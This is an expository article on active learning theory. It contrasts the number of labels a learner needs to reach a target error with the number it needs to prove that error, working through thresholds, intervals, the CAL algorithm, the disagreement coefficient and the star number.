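# Asymptotic versus verifiable label complexity in active learning

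## Two ways to count the labels a learner needs

Active learning is a form of machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples an expert will label. It usually produces a classifier, a rule that sorts examples into two kinds, written +1 and −1. In many applications, examples are easy to collect but labels are slow or expensive to obtain. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, gives the example of web pages, which a program can collect quickly and in large numbers but a person has to examine one by one to label by type. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, notes that building ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labelled pictures, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries and more than two years. In medicine and robotics, a label may require a specialist's time, special equipment or a physical experiment. In plant breeding, the label is the crop that a given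 treatment produces, and trying out the treatments takes months to years (Hino, 2020, *Active Learning*).

The natural measure of an active learner is the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy. This can mean the number of labels after which its classifier has that accuracy, or the number after which the learner can also show that it does. The second number can be far larger than the first.

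### The setting

Examples are independent draws from a probability distribution D. A single classifier h\*, the target, determines the label of every example, and h\* belongs to a known set C of classifiers, the concept class. Theorists call this noiseless arrangement the realizable setting: the expert makes no mistakes and some classifier in C is perfect. The error rate of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh random example:

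er(h) = P(h(x) ≠ h\*(x))

The person paying for the labels chooses two numbers in advance. The first, ε, is the highest error rate they will tolerate, such as 0.01. The second, δ, is the highest probability they will accept of the error rate exceeding ε, which can happen because a random sample may be unrepresentative. In passive learning, the expert labels examples drawn at random. An active learner sees a large pool of unlabelled examples and requests labels one at a time, using the answers so far to choose the next example. The theory counts only the label requests, not the unlabelled examples.

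The number of labels a passive learner needs depends on how rich C is. Most interesting classes are infinite, so the standard measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension rather than the number of classifiers. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which some set of d points can receive all 2^d possible labellings from classifiers in C. Threshold classifiers on a line label every point from some cut-off rightwards +1 and every point to its left −1. They can give one point either label, but they cannot label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1, so d = 1. Interval classifiers, which label points between two end-points +1 and all others −1, can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points +1, −1, +1 from left to right, so d = 2. When d is finite, the labels of order (d/ε) log(1/ε) + (1/ε) log(1/δ) randomly drawn points are enough for any target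 and any distribution.

Two more objects describe what a learner knows part-way through. The version space V is the set of classifiers in C that agree with every label so far. The region of disagreement is the set of examples on which V is still divided:

DIS(V) = {x : h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x) for some h₁, h₂ in V}

In the realizable setting, the target is always in the version space V. If every classifier in V gives an example the same label, that label must be correct, so the learner doesn't need to request it. Because the target is in V, any classifier the learner picks from V has error at most the diameter of V, which is the largest probability that two classifiers in V disagree on a random example.

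### Binary search for a threshold

Suppose the examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is a threshold somewhere in that range. The learner asks for the label at 1/2 and gets −1, so the threshold lies to the right. It then asks for the labels at 3/4, 7/8 and 13/16, in that order, and gets −1, +1 and +1. After these four labels, the threshold lies between 3/4 and 13/16, an interval of width 1/16. This interval is the region of disagreement, and the version space consists of the thresholds inside it.

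Each label halves the bracket. After k labels its width is 2^−k, and any threshold inside it has error at most 2^−k, so about log₂(1/ε) labels are enough.

Labelling random examples does much worse because, as Mohri's lecture slides for *Advanced Machine Learning* note, at least one labelled example has to land within about ε of the threshold, and a random example does so with probability of order ε. For example, a passive learner might cut at the leftmost positive example in its sample. If the true threshold is not within ε of the end of the line, the learner's error exceeds ε exactly when none of its m examples falls within ε to the right of the threshold, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^m. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for m gives the last column below.

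| Error rate ε | Labels, binary search | Labels, random examples (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 14 | 29,956 |

A tenfold improvement in accuracy costs the binary search three or four more labels. It costs the passive learner ten times as many.

The learner can verify its accuracy without requesting extra labels, because its bracket determines the largest error its classifier could have. It can stop as soon as the bracket is narrow enough. This also holds when the learner has only a finite pool of examples. Hanneke sorts m unlabelled examples along the line and searches for the place where the labels change, which takes at most log₂(m) + 1 requests. The learner can then fill in all m labels without error. For a pool of 1,024 examples, it requests at most 11 labels and ends up with the same labelled sample that a passive learner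 would need 1,024 labels to obtain, along with every guarantee that such a sample carries.

Thresholds are the standard textbook example of the benefits of active learning, but they are a little misleading because finding an accurate classifier and proving that it is accurate take about the same number of labels. For intervals, the proof can require more labels than the search.

### The two definitions

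Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman formally separated the two counts in their 2008 conference paper, *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*. They call label complexity "sample complexity". Both of their definitions assume a fixed class C and a fixed distribution D. In both, an active learner takes a label budget t and the confidence parameter δ, requests at most t labels, and returns a classifier h_t.

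For verifiable label complexity the learner must also return a number ε̂_t, its own upper bound on the error of h_t. A function S(ε, δ, h\*) is a verifiable label complexity if some learner exists such that, for every target h\* in C, every ε below 1/2 and every δ below 1/4, any budget t ≥ S(ε, δ, h\*) gives

P(er(h_t) ≤ ε̂_t ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Once the label budget is large enough, the learner very probably has both a classifier with low error and a correct bound showing that the error is low. This bound may depend only on what the learner can observe.

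For the other count, the true label complexity, the bound disappears and the condition shrinks to

P(er(h_t) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Under the second definition, the classifier is very probably good, but no one has to be able to confirm that it is. Any function that meets the first definition also meets the second, but the reverse is often false.

Taken literally, the first inequality constrains ε̂_t only once t has reached S. A learner could therefore output 1/t² as its "bound" without looking at any labels, and the inequality would still hold from some budget onwards for any target on which the learner's error eventually falls faster than 1/t². To certify the error, ε̂_t must be a confidence bound in the ordinary sense, valid at every budget and for every target, with probability at least 1 − δ.

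S depends on h\*, which the learner is trying to find. Under the second definition, a budget may therefore be sufficient even though the learner cannot tell that it is. Hanneke acknowledges that true label complexity is useful for designing algorithms but is a poor guide to how many labels to buy in a particular application. If one algorithm has a smaller true label complexity than another on all targets and distributions, it is the better algorithm, other things being equal, even if no user can ever detect how much better it is.

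Much of the older literature describes the verifiable count in another way. The learner receives ε in place of a budget, asks for as many labels as it sees fit, and stops by itself. Hanneke calls such learners self-verifying. Balcan and colleagues treat the two descriptions as essentially equivalent, since a learner that knows when to stop must have a bound of ε in hand at that moment. The conversion is easy in both directions:

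- Given a learner that outputs bounds, run it with budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 labels and so on, and stop the first time the bound is at most ε. Doubling the budget keeps the total within a constant multiple of what the last run needed. Each run uses a smaller share of δ, so that the chance of any bound failing stays below δ overall.
- Given a learner that stops by itself, ask it for error 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until the budget runs out. Return the classifier from the last completed run, with that run's error level as the bound. This costs at most modest extra factors.

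### What "asymptotic" means here

Results about true label complexity usually take the form o(1/ε), read "little-o of one over ε". A function φ(ε) is o(1/ε) if the ratio of φ(ε) to 1/ε approaches 0 as ε approaches 0. Both log(1/ε) and 1/√ε qualify, but half of 1/ε does not, because its ratio to 1/ε is always one half.

Asymptotic notation omits constants, which in active learning can depend on the target. Balcan and colleagues state in a footnote that ε goes to 0 while everything else, including δ and h\*, stays fixed. If a learner needs 1,000 × log₂(1/ε) labels for some target, its label complexity is o(1/ε), which the field calls an exponential improvement. At ε = 0.01, however, the learner needs about 6,600 labels, while 1/ε is only 100. The formula falls below 1/ε only when ε is smaller than about 0.00007. An asymptotic guarantee implies that such a crossing point exists for each target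 but doesn't specify its value.

Worst-case analysis instead fixes ε first and then takes the worst case over distributions. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) defines the minimax label count for passive learning as the smallest number of labels that suffices for every distribution under consideration. The hardest target may therefore differ between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.001.

The distinction between finding a good classifier and proving that it is good depends on whether the label count may vary with the target and distribution. If some count S(ε, δ) were sufficient for all targets in C, a learner could request that many labels and output ε as its error bound, and the theorem would justify that bound. Balcan and colleagues accordingly note that the two counts are equal once the dependence on the target and distribution is removed. They can differ only when some targets need far fewer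 labels than others and the learner cannot tell which kind it has.

The distinction was rarely needed in passive learning. The passive guarantee above, of order 1/ε up to a logarithm, is the same for every target, so a passive learner can compute a valid bound from d, δ and the number of labels alone. Its true error seldom shrinks much faster than that bound, because for any passive algorithm there are usually targets on which it needs order 1/ε labels even with the target fixed. With thresholds, for example, the bracket around the threshold is about 2/t wide after t random labels, and the error of a cut inside it is typically a fair fraction of that width, so verifying a given accuracy takes about as many labels as reaching it. There are exceptions, such as a learner whose default guess happens to be the target and so has zero error before it sees any label, but for most non-trivial problems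 the two counts agree up to constants. An active learner's true error can shrink far faster than 1/t, and the bound may not shrink as fast.

### How the distinction arose

Early active learning theory looked for more cases where, as with the threshold, a number of labels logarithmic in 1/ε is enough. The best-known success was the class of linear separators through the origin, with data spread uniformly over a sphere. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) showed that this result depends on the separator passing through the origin. If the separator can miss the origin, then even in two dimensions, with data on a circle, some targets need order 1/ε labels "no matter what active learning scheme is used", while others in the same class need only order log(1/ε).

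Dasgupta described the verifiable version of the task. He argued that if the version space has a diameter greater than ε, any classifier the learner picks from it will have error above ε/2 for some target that remains possible, so active learning "is about reducing the diameter" of the version space. This holds for a learner that must guarantee low error for every target it has not ruled out, but one that only has to be right about the actual target may succeed long before the diameter is small.

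Researchers kept finding simple classes with lower bounds of order 1/ε, and some concluded that active learning does not help with most problems. Others looked for conditions under which it does help. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* describes two such lines of work, one restricting the distribution of the data and the other letting the label count depend explicitly on the best classifier.

Balcan and colleagues pointed out that traditional analyses had counted the labels needed both to produce a good classifier and to prove that it is good. The lower bounds were correct, but they applied to the labels needed for the proof. In Dasgupta's circle example, the hard targets are mostly lines that cut off a region of probability about ε. The set of hard targets therefore changes as ε shrinks, and any one target stops being hard once ε is far smaller than the probability of the region it cuts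 off. If the target is fixed and the learner doesn't have to prove its classifier is good, the number of labels needed grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε approaches zero. Their 2008 paper proves this for every concept class of finite VC dimension, and Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan (2010) published the journal version under the same title.

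## A worked case: finding an interval, and proving there is none

An interval has two ends instead of a threshold's one, which is enough to make the two counts differ. Suppose the examples are spread evenly over [0, 1], and the target is the interval from a to b. Each example could be a dose of a drug, labelled +1 if it helps. The helpful doses form an interval because too little has no effect and too much does harm. The width w = b − a is also the probability that a random example is positive. The class includes the all-negative classifier, an interval of width zero, which would mean that no dose helps. Assume that the pool of unlabelled examples is large enough to contain one as close as needed to any point.

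### The two-phase learner

With a threshold, a −1 label shows that the cut-off lies to the right, but with an interval it shows only that the queried point is outside. The interval may lie on either side of that point, or there may be no interval, so the learner can't tell which way to continue a binary search. Once the learner has a positive point x, each side of x is a threshold problem, because the labels change only once between 0 and x, from −1 to +1, and only once between x and 1, from +1 to −1.

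Balcan and colleagues use this in a learner with two phases:

1. Label random points until one of them is positive.
2. Run one binary search to the left of that point and another to its right. Return the smallest interval that contains every positive label.

If the label budget runs out during the first phase, the smallest such interval is empty, so the learner answers "all negative".

The probability that the first phase finds no positive in m labels is (1 − w)^m, where w is the width of the interval. For w = 0.2, 14 labels reduce this to 0.044, below δ = 0.05. If ε = 0.01, the second phase has to shrink the bracket at each end to 0.005. Neither bracket starts wider than 1, so eight halvings per end are enough, and the total is at most 14 + 16 = 30 labels.

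An interval of width 0.001 is much harder to find. The learner needs about 2,995 random labels to hit it with 95% probability. After that, the learner needs at most 15 labels per end to reach ε = 0.0001, and at most 21 to reach ε = 0.000001.

These counts and the ones that follow are direct calculations, not published figures. The last column of the table is for a passive learner that returns the smallest interval around the positive points in a random sample of m points. Its error is the sum of the gaps it leaves at the two ends, which exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)^m + mε(1 − ε)^(m−1).

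| Width w | Error rate ε | Labels to find a positive | Labels for both ends | Total | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 14 | 16 | 30 | 473 |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 14 | 30 | 44 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 2,995 | 30 | 3,025 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 2,995 | 42 | 3,037 | about 4,740,000 |

The large term, 2,995, depends on the target's width w and on δ, but not on ε. Making the error rate a hundred times smaller adds 12 labels. For any fixed interval, the label count is therefore a constant of order 1/w plus a term that grows with log(1/ε).

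The constant matters most when ε is close to w. The learner's interval always lies inside the true one, so its error never exceeds w. If w = 0.001 and the user will accept an error rate of 0.001 or more, the learner can answer "all negative" without any labels. If the user asks for slightly less than 0.001, the learner has to find the interval and needs about 3,000 labels. A passive learner needs about 4,700 at that point, so the active learner saves little. At ε = 0.000001, the active learner uses about 1,500 times fewer labels than the passive one.

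Hanneke analyses a version of this learner that fixes its label budget n in advance. It uses half of the budget on random labels, returns "all negative" if none of them is positive, and otherwise uses the rest for the two searches. Because he measures the average error instead of the error that holds with probability 1 − δ, the chance of missing the interval has to shrink along with ε. Finding a positive then takes (2/w) ln(1/ε) labels, or about 27,600 for w = 0.001 and ε = 0.000001. This number grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks.

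A more systematic search would lower the constant. The learner could label the midpoint, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and so on. This always finds an interval of width 0.2 within 7 labels and one of width 0.001 within 1,023. The learner can't guarantee much better, because m labels leave some stretch of at least 1/(m + 1) unlabelled, and a narrower interval fits inside it. Hanneke calls the dependence on w fundamental to the problem. This dependence is also why a worst-case analysis finds no benefit from active learning here, because for any ε, some intervals are only slightly wider than ε.

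### Proving that there is no interval

If the target is all negative, the learner's default answer is correct before it requests any labels, so the true label complexity is 0 for every ε. The learner still needs labels to prove that the answer is correct.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, one way to get a certificate is to label the 99 points 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99. If all are negative, any interval still possible must fit between two neighbouring points, so its width is below 0.01. The all-negative classifier is therefore certain to have error below 0.01. More generally, t evenly spaced negative labels bound the error by 1/(t + 1), even though the true error is 0 if there is no interval.

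Choosing points more cleverly cannot reduce the number of labels needed by much. Suppose some learner can produce the certificate with at most m labels. Cut the line into 49 equal cells, each with probability 1/49, just over 2ε. When the target is all negative, the learner's labels fall into at most m of these cells, so the cells' probabilities of receiving a label sum to at most m. At least one cell, which we call J, therefore receives a label with probability at most m/49.

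Now consider a second target that is positive on J and negative everywhere else. Unless the learner labels a point in J, it gets exactly the same answers as it would from the all-negative target, so it returns the same classifier with the same certificate. If the certificate was correct for the all-negative target, the classifier labels at most 0.01 of the line positive. It therefore gets more than 0.01 of the line wrong under the second target, since J is wider than 0.02. The same certificate is now false. (The cells have to be wider than 2ε, and not just wider than ε, because the learner might hedge by returning a narrow interval instead of "all negative".)

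The last step compares probabilities:

- Under the all-negative target, the learner must issue a correct certificate with probability at least 0.95.
- It does this without labelling any point in J with probability at least 0.95 − m/49.
- Under the second target, that same event produces a false certificate, which may happen with probability at most 0.05.

So 0.95 − m/49 can be at most 0.05, which means that m is at least 44.1. The learner needs at least 45 labels.

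The same argument works for any ε and any δ below 1/2. If K is the largest whole number below 1/(2ε), a certificate needs at least (1 − 2δ)K labels, and about 1/ε evenly spaced labels are enough. Both bounds are of order 1/ε.

| Error rate ε | Labels to be right, all-negative target | Minimum labels to prove it | Labels that suffice to prove it | Labels to find and prove an interval of width 0.2 |
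|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 45 | 99 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 450 | 999 | 36 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 4,500 | 9,999 | 44 |

The lower bound also covers learners that adapt to the answers they get. As long as every answer is −1, the learner gains no information about where to look next, so it could have fixed its list of points beforehand. This removes the usual advantage of active learning. A random audit, in which the expert labels randomly drawn points to test a finished classifier, would need 299 negative labels to certify an error rate of 0.01 with 95% confidence. Spacing the points evenly reduces this number by a factor of three, and that factor stays about the same as ε shrinks. Hanneke notes that the journal version by Balcan and colleagues proves the general result that, when the data distribution is continuous, certifying the all-negative target takes essentially as many labels as passive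 learning.

### What one positive label changes

For a single interval, only the all-negative target stays hard to certify as ε approaches zero. Once the learner has a positive point, the true ends must lie inside its two brackets, so the combined width of the brackets bounds the error. The 30 labels the learner uses to find an interval of width 0.2 to within 0.01 are therefore also enough to prove that accuracy.

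A narrow interval is an intermediate case. Suppose w = 0.001 and ε = 0.01. The 99 evenly spaced labels will probably all miss the interval, and the learner can then correctly certify that "all negative" has error at most 0.01. As ε shrinks, the number of labels needed for the certificate at first grows in proportion to 1/ε, just as it does when there is no interval. Once the spacing is fine enough to hit the interval, each further halving of ε takes only about two more labels.

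Balcan and colleagues describe the same situation by splitting the class in two. One part contains only the intervals of positive width. A learner that knew the target was in this part could find and certify it with order 1/w + log(1/ε) labels. The other part contains only the all-negative classifier, so a learner that knew the target was there would need no labels. The learner needs order 1/ε labels when it has to work out which part contains the target.

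In practice, someone may be able to supply the first positive example. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, point out that any known positive reduces the number of labels needed to learn an interval from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). They are motivated by classification problems in which one class is so rare that finding a single member can use up the whole label budget. For example, a random batch of text is unlikely to contain any hate speech, but a person building a filter can find plenty with a web search.

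They model this person as an oracle called SEARCH. The learner gives SEARCH a set of classifiers, and SEARCH returns a labelled example that all of them get wrong, or reports that there is none. If the set contains only the all-negative classifier, any example returned must be positive, and the learner can begin the binary searches.

If SEARCH reports that there is no such example, the learner has proof that the target is all negative, again without any labels. This proof depends on the strong assumption that the oracle reports "none" only when no counterexample exists. A person who searches and finds nothing may have missed one. A positive example is useful however the person found it, because the expert can check its label, but an unsuccessful search proves that there is no interval only if the search was exhaustive. The 1/ε labels were needed for that exhaustive search.

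### When a second interval may be hidden

Now let the class contain unions of up to two intervals, and let the target be the single interval from 0.4 to 0.6. Hanneke says any effective strategy for such classes has two components. One searches, perhaps at random, for at least one example from each positive or negative region, and the other locates the boundaries between those regions. If the learner returns a union that fits its labels with as few intervals as possible, the same 30 labels are still enough for an error rate of 0.01.

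These labels no longer prove anything close to 0.01, because the target might have a second piece that the learner hasn't seen. Beygelzimer and colleagues observe in their analysis of unions of intervals that the learner could have missed either another positive interval in the negative region or a negative gap that splits the known interval in two. A certificate therefore has to cover the whole line, including the part that looks positive.

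The argument about cells gives a lower bound on the number of labels. Cutting each negative stretch into 19 cells and the positive stretch into 9 makes 47 cells, all wider than 0.02. Reversing the labels in any one cell produces another target in the class, since it never has more than two intervals. A learner that skips a cell can't distinguish the original target from the one with that cell reversed. By the same calculation as before, a learner needs at least 43 labels to certify an error rate of 0.01.

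About 130 labels are enough. The learner labels 124 points spaced 0.008 apart, then uses 6 more labels to halve the bracket at each end three times. A hidden piece can then account for at most 0.008 of error and the two ends for at most 0.001 each, for a total of at most 0.01. The difference is much larger at ε = 0.0001, where 44 labels are enough to find the interval but proving it takes at least 4,498.

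This applies to every single-interval target, wherever it lies and however wide it is. In the one-interval problem, the only hard case was a single classifier that a user might dismiss as a curiosity. Allowing unions of two intervals means that every target with one interval takes many labels to certify, though none takes more labels to find than before.

Suppose instead that the target has two well-separated intervals, of widths 0.2 and 0.001. The learner needs about 2,995 random labels to hit the narrow interval, then at most 16 more for each of the four ends to reach ε = 0.0001, for a total of about 3,060. Once it has a positive label from each interval and a negative label between them, the class allows no third interval, so the brackets around the four ends again provide a certificate.

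The narrow piece could equally be a gap of width 0.001 inside a wide interval, and finding it would take the same number of labels. For unions of k intervals, Balcan and colleagues therefore express the number of labels in terms of the weight of the target's smallest positive or negative piece, which replaces w.

For larger k too, certifying a target takes few labels once the learner has found every interval, provided the target needs all k of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that after SEARCH has supplied positive examples from k different intervals, with negative examples separating them, the disagreement coefficient (a standard measure of how quickly labels shrink the region of disagreement) is at most 4k, whatever the value of ε. For a target made of k intervals, their algorithm makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) calls to SEARCH. Apart from lower-order factors, it requests on the order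 of k³ log(1/ε) + k² log³(1/ε) labels. It does not require k as an input, but it relies on SEARCH reporting correctly that there is nothing left to find.

### Why the learner cannot tell which case it is in

A learner that has only labels gets no such report. Suppose it has found the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and has seen only negative labels elsewhere. The target may be that single interval, in which case the classifier is nearly perfect and further searching will add nothing. But the target may also include a second interval in a stretch without labels, and then the classifier's error is at least the width of that second interval. Both targets fit every label seen so far. As Hanneke says of this class, the learner knows only the maximum number of intervals, not how many the target has.

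More labels reduce the width of any interval that could still be hidden, but they never prove that there is none. The learner will eventually find a second interval if one exists, and its classifier will then improve. If there isn't one, the classifier was already good, but the learner can never confirm this from labels.

Knowledge from outside the data can settle the question with few labels. If a pharmacologist knows that any range of helpful doses must cover at least 0.05 of the scale, 19 evenly spaced negative labels prove that no dose helps, with an error rate of zero. If the user knows that the target is exactly one interval, the 30 labels that find the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 also certify it. In both cases, the certificate is only as reliable as the assumption.

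## Learning until the error can be proved

The binary searches for thresholds and intervals depend on the examples lying along a line. In *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) proposed a more general learner, now called CAL after their initials. It works for any concept class and always has a bound on its own error.

### The CAL algorithm

CAL starts with the whole class C as its version space V and repeats these steps:

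1. Draw an unlabelled example at random.
2. If all the classifiers in V give it the same label, move on without asking the expert.
3. Otherwise request the label, and remove from V every classifier that gets the example wrong.
4. Compute the diameter of V. If it is at most ε, stop and return any classifier in V, with the diameter as the certificate.

Cohn and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling examples that teach the learner nothing new. When a learner requests labels for random examples, the chance that the next label is informative is the probability that the example falls in the region of disagreement, which shrinks towards zero as the learner improves. If the learner draws examples only from inside the region, every label removes some classifiers from V. This approach suits problems like speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling them is laborious.

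The certificate is valid because noiseless labels never remove the target from V, so every classifier in V disagrees with the target with probability at most the diameter of V.

If the learner knows the distribution D, this bound holds with certainty for every target and after every label, so the learner can check the diameter after each one and stop as soon as it is small enough. The proof works for any way of choosing the queries, but it requires the target to be in C and every label to be correct. One wrong label can remove the target from V and make every later certificate false.

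Cohn and colleagues bounded the error by the probability of the whole region of disagreement. Balcan and colleagues bound it by the diameter, which is never larger and can be much smaller. After the 99 evenly spaced negative labels in the search for an interval, a narrow interval could still lie in any of the gaps, so the region of disagreement has probability 1. But any two intervals that remain possible differ on less than 0.02 of the line, so the diameter is below 0.02. The all-negative classifier differs from each of them on less than 0.01. A learner that returns a classifier near the middle of V can therefore report an error bound smaller than the diameter, at best half of it.

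Computing the exact region of disagreement is often difficult, even for rectangles in a plane. Cohn and colleagues suggest approximating it with a slightly larger or smaller region. A larger region wastes some labels, but its probability is still a valid error bound. A smaller one may leave out points that the classifier gets wrong.

They show how this can happen with a neural network. A simple method treats the network as uncertain wherever its output is between 0.1 and 0.9, but this measures the uncertainty of only one network, and many others may fit the same labels and disagree with it. In their example, the positive examples form two separate regions, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds, the learner had concentrated its queries on the region it had already found and ignored the other, which the network's confidence did not reveal. This is the same problem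 as the hidden second interval.

### The disagreement coefficient

CAL needs few labels when the region of disagreement shrinks at about the same rate as the error of the classifiers in V. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures whether it does. Let B(h, r) be the set of classifiers in C that differ from h with probability at most r. The coefficient of h is

θ = the supremum over r > 0 of P(DIS(B(h, r))) / r

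The numerator is the probability of the examples on which at least two classifiers this close to h disagree. With examples spread evenly over [0, 1], it is easy to compute for the cases already discussed:

- **A threshold.** The thresholds within r of the target have cut-offs up to r to either side of the true one. They disagree on a stretch of width 2r, so θ = 2.
- **An interval of width w.** If r is smaller than w, any interval within r of the target must overlap it, and its ends can move by at most r. The region of disagreement is at most 4r wide, giving a ratio of at most 4. Once r exceeds w, the set also contains tiny intervals anywhere on the line, because replacing the target with one of them changes only slightly more than w of the labels. The region is then the whole line, and the ratio is 1/r. So θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w, which is 5 for w = 0.2 and 1,000 for w = 0.001.
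- **The all-negative target.** Every interval of width r is within r of the target, and such intervals cover the whole line. The ratio is 1/r for every r, so θ is infinite.

If the class allows two intervals, θ is also infinite for any target with only one interval, because a second interval of width r could be anywhere outside the first.

The coefficient leads to a label count. Suppose that every classifier left in V has error at most r. Then V lies inside B(h\*, r), so its region of disagreement has probability at most θr. CAL's next labels come from random examples inside this region, and the standard guarantee for random examples applies there. After about θ·d·log θ labels, plus a term for δ, every classifier still in V is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(2θ) of the region. Its overall error is then at most θr × 1/(2θ) = r/2. Each round of this kind halves r, so about log₂(2/ε) rounds bring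 every error down to ε/2. Any two remaining classifiers then differ by at most ε, and CAL stops. Balcan and colleagues state the resulting bound on the verifiable label complexity as

θ · d · polylog(1/(εδ))

where "polylog" means some power of the logarithm. When θ is finite, the learner gets exponential savings together with a certificate.

The argument uses only values of r down to ε/2. For the all-negative target, we can therefore replace θ with 2/ε, and the bound becomes 1/ε times logarithmic factors, which is no better than random labelling. This agrees with the lower bound of order 1/ε for proving that there is no interval.

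*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv) gives a tighter analysis of CAL, based on the size of the smallest subset of the labelled examples that leaves the same version space as the full set. For a threshold, two examples are enough: the nearest one on each side of the cut-off. For an interval with at least one known positive, four are enough. If every label is negative when learning an interval, the subset must include all the examples, because dropping any one would allow a small interval around that point.

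This number limits how often CAL requests a label. If CAL requests the label of the latest of m random examples, the answer shrinks V, so that example must be in the smallest subset. Each of the m examples is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of a request is at most the size of the subset divided by m. For a threshold, this bound is at most 2/m, which adds up to at most about 15 requests on average over the first 1,000 examples. For the all-negative target, the subset contains all m examples, so the bound is m/m = 1, and CAL requests every label.

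Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, notes that other methods sometimes need fewer labels than CAL. For a threshold drawn at random from the line, CAL needs about 15 labels on average to certify an error rate of 0.001, while binary search needs 10. CAL needs more because it queries random points in the interval that could still contain the threshold, instead of the midpoint.

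The best-known class where every target has a certificate that needs few labels is linear separators through the origin, with data spread uniformly over a sphere. On a circle, such a separator is a line through the centre, which crosses the circle at two opposite points. Separators within r of the target can rotate by up to πr radians in either direction, so they disagree on four arcs of length πr. Since the circumference is 2π, this region has probability 2r and θ = 2, the same as for a threshold. In n dimensions, more of the sphere's surface lies close to any separator, and θ grows in proportion to √n. Since d = n, CAL needs about n^1.5 labels times a polylogarithmic factor.

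If the separator doesn't have to pass through the origin, the coefficient θ depends on how evenly the separator divides the data. Balcan and colleagues show that θ is at most of order √n/λ, where λ is the probability of the smaller side. A separator that cuts off a thousandth of the sphere therefore takes many labels to certify, and θ is infinite for one that leaves all the data on one side.

### The star number and the worst case

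The disagreement coefficient depends on both the target and the data distribution, but a user may want a guarantee that depends only on the class. Steve Hanneke and Liu Yang provide one in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, using a quantity they call the star number. Points x₁, ..., x_s form a star set if there is a classifier h₀ such that, for each point, the class contains a classifier that disagrees with h₀ on that point and agrees with h₀ on all the others. The star number s is the size of the largest star set in the class, or infinity if there are star sets of every size.

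The star number s is 2 for thresholds, because the cut-off can move past the nearest point on either side but can't pass a more distant point without also changing the nearer one's label. For intervals, s is infinite. If h₀ labels all the points negative, a narrow interval around any one point changes only that point's label, however many points there are. The star number is also infinite for axis-aligned rectangles and for linear separators in two or more dimensions. It is always at least the VC dimension.

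Hanneke and Yang use s to bound the number of labels that an active learner needs in the worst case over all targets and distributions, when the labels are noiseless. For ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3, and up to constant factors, this number is at least

max{ min(s, 1/ε), d, log min(1/ε, |C|) }

and at most

min{ s, d/ε, s·d/log s } · log(1/ε)

If s is finite, the number of labels grows in proportion to log(1/ε). If s is infinite, it is at least of order 1/ε, and no rate between these two is possible. These bounds apply with or without a certificate, because the worst-case number of labels is the same in both cases.

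The lower bound for an infinite star number generalizes the all-negative problem. The data are drawn uniformly from a star set of K points, where K is just below 1/(2ε). These points replace the cells in the interval argument. If the target is h₀, each label rules out just one of the surrounding classifiers, so the learner can't certify h₀ until it has labelled most of the points. A class with an infinite star number has a large enough star set for every ε.

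A class with an infinite star number can still have small certificates if the data are favourable. For example, linear separators through the origin have an infinite star number in three or more dimensions, but CAL certifies them with few labels when the data are uniform on the sphere. If the data instead lie on a small circle of the sphere, a separator can cut off any one point from the rest, so the circle contains star sets of any size. The exponential savings for this class therefore depend on the distribution.

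Hanneke and Yang also prove that almost every earlier measure of difficulty, including the disagreement coefficient, equals the star number s in the worst case over distributions. If s is finite, CAL therefore needs few labels to certify its error, whatever the data distribution. For intervals of width at least w on [0, 1], the star number is between ⌊2/w⌋ and ⌊2/w⌋ + 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. If a pharmacologist knows that any range of helpful doses covers at least 0.05 of the scale, the star number falls from infinity to between 40 and 42.

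### Certificates between the two extremes

For a fixed distribution, there are also intermediate cases in which a certificate takes more than a logarithmic number of labels but still fewer than order 1/ε. In an aside to a 2008 proof, Balcan and colleagues note that the verifiable label complexity is o(1/ε) if the boundary of every classifier in the class has probability zero. The boundary of a classifier h is the limit of DIS(B(h, r)) as r goes to 0, or roughly the examples on which classifiers arbitrarily close to h still disagree. Thresholds meet this condition because the boundary of each one is its cut-off, a single point of probability zero. Intervals do not, because the boundary of the all-negative classifier is the whole line.

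To see why this is enough, suppose the learner uses a third of its t labels on random examples. The surviving classifiers are then close to the target, so the region of disagreement has some small probability p. The learner then draws new random examples and requests labels only for those in the region. Another t/3 labels cover about t/(3p) examples, because the surviving classifiers agree on the labels of the rest. If the boundary has probability zero, p shrinks towards zero as t grows, so this fully labelled sample grows faster than t. The ordinary guarantee for a random sample of that size then provides the certificate.

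Balcan and colleagues say the condition holds for every class of VC dimension 1, and for any class when the data distribution is confined to a countable set of points. In the countable case, two classifiers that disagree with probability less than that of a given point must agree on that point, so no point of positive probability can be in a boundary.

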